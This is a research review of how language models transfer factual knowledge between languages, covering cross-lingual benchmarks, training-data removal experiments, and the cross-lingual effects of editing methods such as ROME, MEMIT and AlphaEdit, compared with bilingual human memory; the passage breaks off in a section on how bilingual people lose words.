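A fluent bilingual can usually answer an English question with a fact learned in Turkish. Matching answers in the two languages aren't enough to show that a language model can do the same. A model that names Paris as the capital of France in both Turkish and English was almost certainly trained on text stating that fact in both languages. It might also guess from cues, for instance by naming an Iranian city when asked about someone with an Iranian name.

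These problems can hide most of a model's failures. Lasik, Dušek and Lango (2026), in *Assessing Cross-lingual Knowledge Conductivity in LLMs*, asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 about 400 real people. When the model answered correctly in English, it also answered correctly in French 94 per cent of the time. They then trained the model on questions and answers about 400 invented people. It answered 47 per cent of the French questions correctly for people who had appeared only in its English training. Some of the difference may arise because extra training is an unusual way to learn facts. But the model's original training data also probably covered many of the real people in both languages.

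### Invented people and mixed languages

The invented people belong to a test called CLKT_X. Each has a birth date, a death date and a home in one of Poland's 20 largest cities. The model learns about all of them in English and about half of them in the query language too, so it gets practice in answering such questions in, say, French. Lasik and colleagues then ask in French about the other half. These are the percentages of correct answers:

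| Asked in | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| French | 47 | 27 |
| Italian | 46 | 28 |
| Polish | 28 | 23 |
| Chinese | 27 | 16 |
| Japanese | 15 | 8 |

Most of these scores are higher than the ones Xiang and colleagues reported. Their model scored between 4 and 16 on questions about invented authors it had learned about in a different language. The practice in the query language may have helped. CLKT_X also uses Polish names and cities, which often keep their spelling in other languages, so the model rarely has to translate an answer. The model still failed on more than half the questions in every language.

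Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to test transfer with knowledge that models already had. They used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and put each question and its four options into a random mixture of five languages. Training data is unlikely to contain such a mixture, so a model has to connect the languages to answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 82 per cent in English to 69 per cent in the mixture.

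This drop reflects more than missing knowledge. Models did worst when only the correct option was in another language. When only one wrong option was in another language, they did better than when everything was in English. They seem to avoid options that aren't in English, regardless of content.

Chua and colleagues also gave models extra training in English on documents about Harry Potter and the TOFU authors. The models improved but still did best in English. The researchers compared each TOFU answer with the English wording of the correct answer, because the models tended to reply in English. A correct answer in French would have scored badly, so the TOFU result may overstate the gap between English and other languages.

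### Facts from a single Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for real facts that would appear in a model's training data in only one language. They chose articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia. For example, only the German Wikipedia had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They used Google's Gemini to write questions from these articles, and human annotators checked the questions and their translations. The test has 384 questions, each in all 12 languages.

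It produces two scores:

overall score = questions right in both the source and query languages ÷ all questions

transfer score = questions right in both ÷ questions right in the source language

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 German questions correctly in German, and 36 of those 60 in Hebrew too. Its overall score is 36 per cent and its transfer score is 60 per cent. A model that answered only five questions correctly in German could still get a perfect transfer score by answering the same five correctly in Hebrew.

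In early 2025, Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score, at 41.6 per cent, with a transfer score of 65.0. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family knew more of the facts, but their transfer scores hardly rose beyond 14 billion parameters. *Are Multilingual Models Actually Improving?* (2026) gives transfer scores for newer models:

| Model | Transfer score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 44.9 |
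| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.0 |

Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, makes a large difference. The rise from 66 to 78 between the two Gemini generations is harder to interpret. The study attributes it mostly to better recall in the source language, and the two models score similarly on its measure of transfer (81.7 and 84.6). Presumably, a model that only just recalls a fact in German counts as knowing it but can easily fail to recall it in Hebrew. The Flash models are not the largest in their families, so the strongest current models may do better.

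ECLeKTic assumes that a fact missing from a language's Wikipedia is also rare in the rest of that language's training text. Where this is wrong, the transfer score is too high.

Goldman and colleagues also gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful prompts:

| Added to the question | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.5 |
| A suggestion to use knowledge from other languages | 35.3 |
| The name of the source language | 41.4 |
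| The source language and the article's title | 47.4 |
| The relevant text, in the source language | 94.3 |

The last row of the table shows that Gemini could read a passage in one language and answer questions about it in another, so poor comprehension explains little of its failure. Poor comprehension may contribute in other cases. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on the same content in different languages, and all five did worse in some languages even when given the information. The middle rows suggest that some of the facts were in Gemini's weights and that it needed a better cue to recall them, although an article's title can give away part of an answer.

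### Removing facts from Persian text

Each of these tests either leaves some doubt about what text the models were trained on or teaches them facts in an unusual way. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, by Romina Oji and colleagues at Linköping University, avoids both problems by controlling the training text. Oji and colleagues started with a small model (572 million parameters) trained on English text. They trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, from which they had removed chosen facts, and mixed in some English so that the model would retain what it had already learned.

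The test covers 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's death in Princeton. For each fact, the researchers completed a Persian sentence with the right answer and with four wrong ones. They took the version to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice. Random guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. In the hard version of the test, the wrong answers resemble the right one. For a question about an Iranian poet's birthplace, all the options might be large Iranian cities, so the poet's name would do little to narrow them down.

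The table gives the percentage of hard questions that each model got right in Persian. The last two columns divide the facts by whether the same model got them right in English:

| Persian training text | All facts | Right in English | Wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full text | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences removed | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
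| All sentences naming the subject removed | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
| Those sentences replaced with neutral ones | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

The model with no Persian training scored 26.0, which is a more realistic floor than 20. Full Persian training added 20.6 points. When the researchers removed every sentence that named Einstein and the other subjects, the training added only 6.4 points, about a third as much. With 500 questions, sampling error alone could shift any of these scores by a couple of points.

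Removing only the sentences that contained both Einstein and Princeton had a smaller effect. Oji and colleagues suspect the model pieced the fact together from neighboring sentences, for instance when one names Einstein and the next says he died in Princeton. Anyone who wants to keep a fact out of a model by filtering its training text would face the same difficulty.

Removing every mention of the subjects took out 8.5 per cent of the Persian text, and a model might do worse simply because it had less to learn from. To test this, Oji and colleagues trained the random-removal model on text with a similar amount taken out (7.8 per cent), but kept every sentence that mentioned a subject or an answer. This model was about as accurate as the one trained on the full text, so the loss of the facts must explain most of the fall to 32.4.

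The best evidence that some facts did transfer is that, after all mentions of the subjects were removed from the Persian text, the model scored 39.9 in Persian on facts it knew in English and 24.4 on facts it didn't. The facts it knew might just be easier, but then the model with no Persian training should show a similar difference, and it shows only 3.4 points. This check is imperfect, because a model that can't read Persian also can't use clues in the Persian sentences.

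In the last row, the researchers replaced the missing sentences with neutral ones, so the model saw the subjects' Persian names without learning anything about them. This made the results worse. Seeing a name is apparently not enough for the model to connect it to the English facts, although the repetitive sentences may themselves have hurt the results.

Transfer also depended on how often the English text mentioned a subject, but even frequent English mentions didn't replace Persian ones. With all Persian mentions removed, the model scored near the floor on subjects that appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English, and 46 to 51 per cent on those that appeared between 100,000 and 10 million times. For subjects with one to ten million English mentions, the model trained on the full Persian text scored 82 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the model trained without the Persian mentions.

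This matters most for subjects from the Persian-speaking world, which appeared a median of 284 times in English, compared with 196,000 for other subjects. Only 25.0 per cent of the Persian-related facts that the model knew in English transferred, against 41.5 per cent of the rest, though the first figure rests on about two dozen facts. When the wrong answers were random instead of hard, the Persian-related facts transferred more often than the rest, at 55.2 per cent against 48.7. A Persian name makes it easy to rule out random foreign cities, so the easier test would have credited the model with knowledge it did not have.

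Oji and colleagues studied one small model and one pair of languages, English and Persian, which use different scripts. The model learned English first and Persian later. Many bilingual people also learn one language after the other, but most multilingual models learn their languages together. A larger model, or one trained on English and German, could transfer more facts between its languages.

### Frequency and script

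In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed a larger model, OLMo-7B, through its original training, which was mostly in English. They tested saved versions of the model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages and counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject and the answer. In the last version they tested, the logarithm of this count had a correlation of 0.93 with the chance of a right answer. The model did most of its learning early, with English accuracy reaching about 80 per cent after 50,000 of the 400,000 training steps they examined and barely rising after that.

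Some right answers, including 373 in Turkish, were surprising because the facts were rare in the language of the question. Liu and colleagues attribute these answers mainly to transfer from English, where the facts were common. Many concern continents or religions, though, which a model can often guess because there are few possible answers. It is hard to tell transfer from guessing unless researchers remove text, as Oji and colleagues did.

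Liu and colleagues also found that hidden states for rare facts the model got right were closer to their English equivalents than those for rare facts it got wrong. The states for the facts it got wrong also moved closer to English during training, but the answers stayed wrong. Similar representations seem to help transfer without guaranteeing it.

A shared script matters more than a shared language family. During OLMo's training, factual recall stopped improving early in Greek, which is related to English but has its own alphabet, while it kept improving in Turkish, which is unrelated but uses Latin letters. In ECLeKTic, facts transferred between Indonesian and the European languages about as well as they did among the European languages. One reason may be that names are often spelled the same or similarly in languages with the same script, and so share tokens.

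Shared spelling cannot be the whole explanation. In CLKT_X, the names keep their Polish spelling even in Japanese questions, but Llama scored 15 in Japanese and 47 in French, so the words around the name must also matter. Xiang and colleagues found very little transfer between English and German, which are closely related and share an alphabet. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier research in which script was the main predictor of transfer, but also evidence that models can form structures common to several languages without any shared pieces of words.

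### Failing to find a fact and failing to express it

Suppose a model correctly answers in English that Marsh was born in Vienna but names the wrong city when asked in Japanese. It may have failed to retrieve the fact, or it may have retrieved "Vienna" and then failed to put it into Japanese. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these failures with the logit lens, which gives a provisional next word for each layer.

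In one test, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered only 21.3 per cent of factual questions asked in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7 per cent of the errors, the correct English answer was the top candidate around layer 21 of 28, but the correct answer in the language of the question never became the top candidate. In the other 78.3 per cent, neither did.

The first group looks like a failure of expression. When Lu and colleagues asked the model just to translate the answers, it got 56.1 per cent right, so it had more ability to translate than it used. They then added a vector to its hidden states that made them more like those for a translation request. This raised the share of correct English candidates that the model turned into correct final answers from 40 to 68 per cent.

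The larger group is more mixed. It probably includes facts that this small model did not know in English either, which are not failures of transfer. The logit lens also favors English, so it could miss a fact that the model retrieved in some other form. But a similar change to an early layer, based on prompts with solved examples, produced more correct English candidates. Some of the facts were therefore in the weights, but the model had not retrieved them when asked in other languages.

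Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern. Telling their model to answer in Turkish closed only a little over a third of the gap. In both studies, expression accounts for a substantial minority of the failures, and most seem to arise earlier.

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose instead that the gap arises because a model's answers vary more in the query language. In a made-up example, a model is asked the English question about Marsh ten times and answers "Vienna" four times, "London" three times and "Paris" three times. Any single answer is more likely wrong than right, but the most common answer, "Vienna", is correct. If the model answered "London" eight times, repeating the question wouldn't help, because the most common answer would be wrong. Piratla and colleagues combined several responses to reduce this variation,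 which raised transfer scores by up to 12 points. This gain is useful, but a model with a transfer score of 65, such as Gemini 2.0 Pro, would still miss many facts.

### Reaching a fact through another language

If the problem were only variation, asking repeatedly in the same language should work about as well as asking through several languages. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* allows a comparison. Diskind and colleagues tested models on facts with Wikipedia coverage in every language of the test, so this experiment is about recall in general rather than transfer alone. Models that answered directly were right 54.6 per cent of the time. Reasoning before the answer had these effects:

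| Language of the reasoning | One attempt | Majority vote of 13 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The language of the question | 62.1 | 61.2 |
| A language the model chose | 70.4 | 75.0 |

Thirteen attempts in the language of the question worked no better than one. Switching languages helped much more, whether or not the model first reasoned about where the fact came from.

The pattern was similar on ECLeKTic, where each fact belongs to one language. Reasoning in the language of the question added 6 points, reasoning in English added 9, and letting the model choose the language added 15, so English is not the best language for recalling every fact. The model did slightly worse when told the true source language than when it worked out the language itself (51.0 against 53.1 per cent), perhaps because thinking about a fact's origin supplies further cues.

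At least one of the attempts contained the right answer up to 44 points more often than direct answers were right, but the best method of choosing among the attempts gained only about 21 points. Some of the right answers among the attempts may have been lucky guesses.

### Skills as well as facts

Language can also affect how well models play games, even though this depends less on isolated facts. In *Skill Issue*, Cheng and colleagues had three small models play six games against themselves in eight languages. One copy of the model might play noughts and crosses in German while the other played in English. The rules and positions were the same, so any consistent advantage had to come from the language. Averaged across the games, English was a strong language for all three models, and Hebrew was among the weakest.

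The researchers scored each language by wins minus losses, divided by the number of games. Google's Gemma 4 scored −0.22 at noughts and crosses in German and +0.25 in English. When it read the game in German but reasoned in English, its score rose to +0.20, so most of the gap came from reasoning in German rather than from reading it. The same change closed about 60 per cent of the gap in SimpleTak. In a simple form of poker, changing the reasoning language barely affected the score.

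Nim is the closest case to factual recall because it has a known winning strategy. Two of the models brought up and used this strategy much less often in Arabic and Hebrew. In most of those games where they did mention it, they had switched to a Latin script partway through their reasoning. The strategy was in the weights, as some of the ECLeKTic facts were, but the models did not reliably recall it in those two languages. These results show which languages a model plays well in, but not which language it learned a skill from.

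### How far the human comparison goes

Models and bilingual people both recall some facts better in the language of learning, and a suitable cue can help both. Elizabeth Spelke recovered her French telephone number by saying it in French, and models recover facts by reasoning in another language. Recall is more likely to depend on the language of learning when someone has read a fact only once, and in models, facts about subjects that were rare in English hardly transferred to Persian.

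The effect is much larger in the model than in people. Spelke and Tsivkin's students were slower in the other language but still highly accurate, and Marian and Kaushanskaya found no significant loss of accuracy on questions with one right answer. Xiang and colleagues' model fell from 99 to 11. Poor learning can't explain the drop, since the model recalled the facts almost perfectly in Turkish. Liu, Wang and colleagues draw the same contrast, noting that bilinguals can usually use their other proficient language to recall a fact.

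Some of this difference comes from the tests. The students only had to choose between two answers, whereas the model had to produce one. People also have a few seconds to translate a question or try to remember where they read something, and a model that answers immediately doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash's transfer score rose from 44.9 to 66.0 when it could reason first, so a reasoning model is the fairer comparison. Even with reasoning, Gemini failed to transfer about a third of the facts it knew.

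Explanations of human memory only partly fit language models. The idea that language acts as a retrieval cue fits facts that a model recalls when it reasons in another language. But the language of the question can determine whether a model recalls the fact at all, while for a person it is usually one cue among many. Verbal storage fits less well. A person can translate the stored words when asked in English, but a model may not translate them when it needs the fact, even if it can do so on request.

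Language-dependent memory is therefore a reasonable analogy for how models fail to recall facts, but a poor guide to how often they fail. As the analogy suggests, a model that answers wrongly in English may still have the fact, and the language of learning is a good place to look for it. But the analogy also suggests that a fact someone knows well in one language will be available in the other with a little more effort. Anyone who relied on that when editing or removing a fact might check the result in only one language.

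## Editing a fact in one language and asking in another

Suppose a model gives Elena Marsh's birthplace as Vienna in both English and Turkish. She was born in Graz, and someone corrects the model using only English examples. A bilingual person who read the correction in English would normally give the new answer in Turkish too. Whether a model does so depends partly on how the correction changes its weights.

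### How ROME changes a fact

Much later work builds on ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They first used *causal tracing*, which Fierro and colleagues later applied to multilingual models, to find the parts of a model that matter most when it recalls a fact. The method adds noise to a subject's name and then restores hidden states. Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, states in the middle layers had a strong effect at the last token of the name, and the MLPs contributed more to this effect than attention did.

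ROME therefore edits a single MLP, which it treats as a memory that turns a key into a value:

value = W × key

W is the MLP's second table of weights. Geva and colleagues used "key" and "value" for single rows of the two tables. In ROME, the key is the whole list of match strengths that a name produces, and the value is the layer's whole output. Changing Marsh's birthplace to Graz takes four steps:

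1. Find the key. The model processes "Elena Marsh" after each of 50 short random passages, and ROME averages the match strengths at the last token of her name.
2. Find the new value. ROME searches for an output that would make the model complete "Elena Marsh was born in" with "Graz". A penalty discourages outputs that would also change how the model completes "Elena Marsh is a". No weights change during this search.
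3. Calculate the *residual*, which is the new value minus the layer's present output for Marsh.
4. Change W so that Marsh's key produces the new value, while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution. If *k* is Marsh's key and *r* is the residual, then

new W = W + *r* × (C⁻¹*k*)ᵀ ÷ (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*)

C is a table that summarizes the keys found in ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles. Its inverse, C⁻¹, makes the edit rely on directions that ordinary keys seldom use. The update is "rank-one" because it can only ever add some multiple of the same residual to the layer's output. For any other key *k*′, the multiple is

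α = (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*′) ÷ (*k*ᵀC⁻¹*k*)

For Marsh's own key, α is 1, so the full change takes effect. In a made-up example that leaves out C, her key is (2, 1) in English and (1, −1) in Turkish. Then α = (2 × 1 − 1 × 1) ÷ (2 × 2 + 1 × 1) = 0.2, so the Turkish question gets a fifth of the change.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements to edit into a model. An edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one. GPT-J scored 16.3 per cent before editing and 99.9 per cent after. On paraphrases of the question, its score rose from 18.6 to 99.1 per cent.

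Even in English, though, editing a fact does not update everything that follows from it. ROME would need separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle".

ROME changes one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), handles about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes it as spreading one calculated change over several layers. MEMIT calculates the best compromise between storing the new facts and preserving the old ones, so an edit may not take full effect. AlphaEdit adds a filter to MEMIT that removes the parts of the change that lie along the directions ordinary keys use most. This protects existing knowledge, but it can weaken an edit whose own key lies partly along those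 directions.

### English edits in four other languages

Verma and colleagues wanted to test whether models store facts in an *interlingua*, a space of meanings that belongs to no language, where a single edit would take effect in every language. The table shows the results of editing CounterFact facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English. The scores are the percentage of edits that succeeded. The odds are the probability of the new answer divided by that of the old one, and the figures show how many times larger the edit made them. (They come from averages of logarithms over all the facts.)

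| | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, score | 50.8 | 72.6 | 49.6 | 46.7 | 33.6 |
| ROME, odds multiplied by | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| MEMIT, score | 5.2 | 13.0 | 7.1 | 8.7 | 0.9 |
| AlphaEdit, score | 97.0 | 89.6 | 58.7 | 54.1 | 57.9 |
| AlphaEdit, odds multiplied by | 2,600 | 100 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

AlphaEdit's scores suggest that more than half of its edits reached Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, but its odds suggest that hardly any of the effect carried over. This is probably because the unedited model had learned the facts poorly in those languages and already gave many of the false answers a higher probability than the true ones. The unedited model's scores would settle this, but Verma and colleagues do not report them. ROME's score of 49.6 in Hindi is even less impressive, because on average its edits moved the model very slightly towards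 the old answer.

Oddly, ROME's English edits score much higher in German than in English. The German odds also rose more, so the model's earlier preferences can't be the only cause. On another set of questions, zsRE, ROME again scored higher in German (82.8 against 76.1), but there the odds rose more in English. The German result is less surprising given how badly ROME did in English, where it had scored 99.9 on a different model. Verma and colleagues chose which layer to edit by how much likelier the new answer became, ignoring the old one. An edit chosen this way could make both answers likelier without putting the new one ahead. Because ROME works on only half of the facts in English, it is a poor test of whether languages share facts. MEMIT is a worse test, and Verma and colleagues acknowledge that it was weak even in English. AlphaEdit gives the clearest evidence that edits made in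 English carry over well to German and barely at all to the other three languages.

### What a Hindi edit needs

To find out why edits fail to carry over, Verma and colleagues compared each English edit with a native edit, the change ROME would have made if someone had edited the same fact in Hindi. Call the English residual *r*₁, the Hindi residual *r*₂ and the Hindi key *k*₂. After the English edit, the layer's output for the Hindi key is

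W*k*₂ + α*r*₁

A native edit would have made it

W*k*₂ + *r*₂

Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between what Hindi needed and what it got:

gap = *r*₂ − α*r*₁

The Hindi residual can be split into a part that points the same way as the English one and a part at right angles to it, *r*⊥. If the first part is γ times as long as the English residual, then *r*₂ = γ*r*₁ + *r*⊥, and

gap = (γ − α)*r*₁ + *r*⊥

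The two terms are at right angles, so Pythagoras's theorem gives the squared length of the gap. Dividing by the squared length of *r*₁ puts every fact on the same scale:

relative squared gap = (γ − α)² + (length of *r*⊥ ÷ length of *r*₁)²

When ROME edits a fact in English at layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, the edit shifts the layer's output for a Hindi question in the same direction as for an English question, but only about 2.5% as far. Editing the fact in Hindi would on average shift the output 23% as far in that direction and 90% as far at a right angle to it.

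In the formula, these averages give (0.231 − 0.025)² + 0.901² ≈ 0.85. The number is only illustrative, because the formula applies to one fact at a time and squaring averages is not the same as averaging squares. With no edit, α would be 0 and the result would be about 0.87, so the English edit closes almost none of the gap. Even if α matched γ perfectly, 0.81 would remain, because changing α doesn't reduce the perpendicular part, 0.901².

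This is similar to the hypothetical neurons whose response to *cat* could change without affecting *gato*. Verma and colleagues found that the perpendicular part accounted for most of the gap in all four languages, including German.

They also tested whether a rule could convert an English residual into the one needed in another language. Three kinds of predictor, one linear and two nonlinear, explained less than 4 per cent of the variation in the other languages' residuals at layer 20. They did not test a converter that also used the translated question, or even just a label for the target language, which might do better.

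When MEMIT edits many facts together, the answer to a Hindi question about Marsh can reflect changes meant for other people in the same batch. For Hindi and Urdu, this leakage was 8 to 20 times as large as the effect of the intended edits, compared with 4 to 5 times for German.

### Matching the keys before editing

If English edits barely carry over to Hindi keys, one remedy is to make the keys more similar before editing. Verma and colleagues further trained the model on parallel translations of facts, using a *contrastive* objective, which rewards hidden states for a subject's name that are similar in two languages and different from those for other subjects. The training covered layers 16 to 25 and included ordinary Wikipedia text to preserve the model's other abilities.

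The keys became much more alike. For Hindi, α rose from 0.025 to 0.618. The table shows what happened to the relative squared gap, calculated from the averages as above, and to ROME's scores on CounterFact:

| Asked in | α before | α after | Gap before | Gap after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.21 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.03 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 1.03 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
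| Urdu | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 33.6 | 39.5 |

After training, the Hindi figure is (0.261 − 0.618)² + 0.952² ≈ 1.03. The English edit now moves the Hindi output 6.2 km east and still no distance north, while the native edit would move it 2.6 km east and 9.5 km north. The eastward movement, which was too small before training, is now too large. By this measure, the English edit leaves Hindi further from its goal than no edit would (about 0.97). A better match between keys transfers more of the English change, which helps only if the output in the other language should change in the same way.

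The scores do not fit that explanation, because a smaller gap did not come with a higher score in any of the four languages. For Urdu, the gap grew from 0.81 to 0.97 while the score rose by more than 12 points. For German, the gap shrank slightly and the score fell by 11 points.

The evidence from individual facts is also weak. Verma and colleagues measured the penalty for editing in English, which is how much less an English edit raised the probability of the new answer than a native edit did. This penalty correlated with the size of the gap in every language, but only at about 0.1 to 0.2, and the gap accounted for at most about 3 per cent of the variation in the penalty.

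One reason may be that edits other than the native one would also work. ROME searches for an output that makes the model produce "Graz", and many different outputs could do so. An English edit may yield a different output from the one ROME would have found in Hindi and still work. Verma and colleagues make the related point that a large gap does no harm if it lies in a direction that has little effect on the answer.

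Their own control experiment supports this. For 21 facts, they compared the original English edit with edits of the same fact worded in other ways. The table shows the length of the part at right angles, relative to the English residual:

| Same fact, expressed as | Part at right angles |
|---|---|
| An English paraphrase | 0.72 |
| The English statement reversed | 0.83 |
| German | 0.83 |
| Urdu | 0.92 |
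| Hindi | 0.94 |
| Chinese | 1.03 |

Much of the mismatch appears without any change of language. Yet ROME's edits usually carry over to English paraphrases, at least in the models Meng and colleagues tested, so a mismatch of 0.72 is evidently not a major obstacle. The additional mismatch in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese is statistically reliable and may well matter. But the German version is no further from the original English statement than the reversed English version is, so the mismatch looks like a general difficulty with rewording that is worse in some languages.

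The Urdu result is not strong evidence against the account either. After the extra training, an English edit multiplied the odds of the new answer in Urdu by only 1.06 on average, a tiny effect given that the score rose 12 points. The training may have changed which answers were more probable in Urdu before any edit. ROME's score in English also rose, from 50.8 to 63.6, so some of the benefit may be unrelated to transfer.

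The method looks unpromising in its present form. It lowered ROME's scores in 14 of 15 comparisons on a second model, Gemma-3-4B. It also lowered Llama's scores by 4 to 8 points in every language on XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Llama's general language ability held up for only one or two passes through the training data.

### Separate edits in Chinese and English

Verma and colleagues used questions translated from English, which may favor facts that a model knows best in English. Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, wrote their 1,010 facts in Chinese first, with help from the model DeepSeek-R1, and then produced English versions. Chinese literature was the largest of the 24 subject areas. The table shows how accurately Llama-3-8B gave the new answers after 1,000 edits with MEMIT:

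| Edited in | Asked in Chinese | Asked in English |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 |

Edits in English or Chinese barely raised scores in the other language above roughly what an unedited model would get. That estimate comes from another method, PMET, which probably changed very little. It scored about 42 to 43 in Chinese and 20 in English, whichever language Hu and colleagues edited in. These scores are above zero because the test gives credit for each matching token, even when the whole answer is wrong. The higher Chinese baseline makes English edits seem to carry over to Chinese fairly well, and better than Chinese edits carry over to English.

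Hu and colleagues then compared the weight changes at layer 12. They treated each change as one long list of numbers and measured the angle between the Chinese list and the English one. The cosine was between 0.027 and 0.042, an angle of about 88 degrees. They conclude that models store knowledge of the two languages in separate subspaces that do not naturally interact.

The angle is weaker evidence for this than it appears. A rank-one change combines a key with a residual, and the cosine between two such changes is the cosine between their (reweighted) keys multiplied by the cosine between their residuals. If both were 0.2, the result would be 0.04. Two edits can therefore be almost perpendicular even when their keys and their residuals both overlap somewhat. Hu and colleagues also did not compare edits of the same facts in two Chinese wordings, so it's hard to know how much of the angle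 is due to language. They studied only two languages and measured angles for one method at one layer.

### Consistent answers without shared edits

Ifergan and colleagues found that edits often failed to carry over between languages in which a model gave the same answers. Their experiments drew on about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts. For each language, they edited 500 facts that a model had answered correctly. Their test is stricter than CounterFact's, because the model has to produce the new answer rather than just give it a higher probability than the old one.

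If BLOOM, the most multilingual model tested, knew a fact in one language, there was on average a 36 per cent chance that it also knew it in a language with a different script. An edit had only an 8.4 per cent chance of carrying over. That figure is low partly because the model couldn't answer many of these questions in the second language to begin with. But even if all the edits that carried over were to facts the model knew in both languages, fewer than a quarter of those facts would have been affected.

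Edits sometimes carried over less well between languages whose answers agreed more. The models' answers agreed more between Cyrillic-script and Latin-script languages than among Cyrillic-script languages, but edits carried over better among the Cyrillic-script ones. One would expect this if a model had learned common facts separately from Russian and French text, but recognized a name more easily in Ukrainian after an edit in Russian because the spelling was similar. A bilingual person who gives the same answer in two languages has probably not learned it twice, so a comparison with people would be misleading here.

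### Why a failed edit does not prove two stores

All these experiments assume that an edit changes the fact where the model stores it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in English in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. For each of 652 facts that GPT-J could recall, they used causal tracing to estimate which layers carried the information, then edited the fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, one at a time.

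Hase and colleagues found that edits did not work best in the layers where tracing located the fact, though they should if an edit works by replacing the stored fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing placed there. Across all layers, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 per cent. Tracing helped only a little more with other editing methods, or when the aim was to strengthen or erase a fact instead of replacing it.

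ROME's edits achieved more than 96 per cent of the possible gain for the new answer at every layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues write that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. They suggest that information about a subject builds up from layer to layer, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute.

An override could make the answers misleading in both directions. In this made-up example, the stored fact adds 5 points to the score for Vienna, in either language. An English edit at another layer adds 8 points for Graz when the question is in English, and α times as much when it is in Turkish:

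| How the model stores Vienna | α | Vienna, asked in Turkish | Graz, asked in Turkish | Turkish answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy for both languages | 0.1 | 5 | 0.8 | Vienna |
| A separate copy for each language | 0.9 | 5 | 7.2 | Graz |

The edit fails to carry over in the first row, even though both languages use the same stored fact, but it carries over in the second, even though each language uses its own. In both cases, the original fact stays in the weights, and the Turkish answer depends on how well the Turkish key matches the one the edit uses.

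The objection is limited because causal tracing shows where hidden states carry information, which may not be where the weights store it. Tracing, rather than editing, may therefore have missed where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues also tested only short English prompts and two models of up to 6 billion parameters. But even if the tracing results are set aside, ROME works at nearly every layer, so a successful edit cannot show which layer holds the fact.

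Ifergan and colleagues partly address this concern by repeating their experiment with ROME, MEMIT and ordinary further training of all the middle layers. The methods' results correlated at 0.87, so the findings are unlikely to depend on ROME's particular formula. But each method started from a prompt in one language and could have overridden a shared fact instead of changing it.

Verma and colleagues tried to answer the objection by choosing the layer separately for each fact. For each of 82 facts, they measured the orthogonal part of the residual at seven layers and kept the layer with the lowest figure. This was a generous test because it used the other language's residual, which someone editing only in English wouldn't have. The average fell by 0.09 to 0.14, depending on the language, but stayed between 0.77 and 0.80. The best layer varied widely, from layer 4 to layer 24 for Hindi. One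 badly chosen layer therefore can't explain the mismatch. However, the layer with the smallest mismatch need not be the one that stores the fact, so the experiment does not show whether the edits reached the place where the fact is stored.

The researchers write that their results do not rule out shared multilingual representations, and they limit their conclusions to three editing methods (ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit), two fairly small models, and short answers. They also did not check whether an edit damages a model's grammar in the other language, which could also cause wrong answers.

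## How bilingual people lose words and knowledge

An edit can change a model's answer while the old fact stays in its weights. People also fail to recall things that are still in their memory. Someone who grew up speaking Turkish and has lived in London for thirty years may see a squirrel and be unable to come up with *sincap*, the Turkish word for it. There are at least three possible reasons:

- *Loss*: the memory of the word is gone.
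- *Inhibition*: the memory is intact, but the brain is holding it back, perhaps because *sincap* used to get in the way when the person wanted to say *squirrel*.
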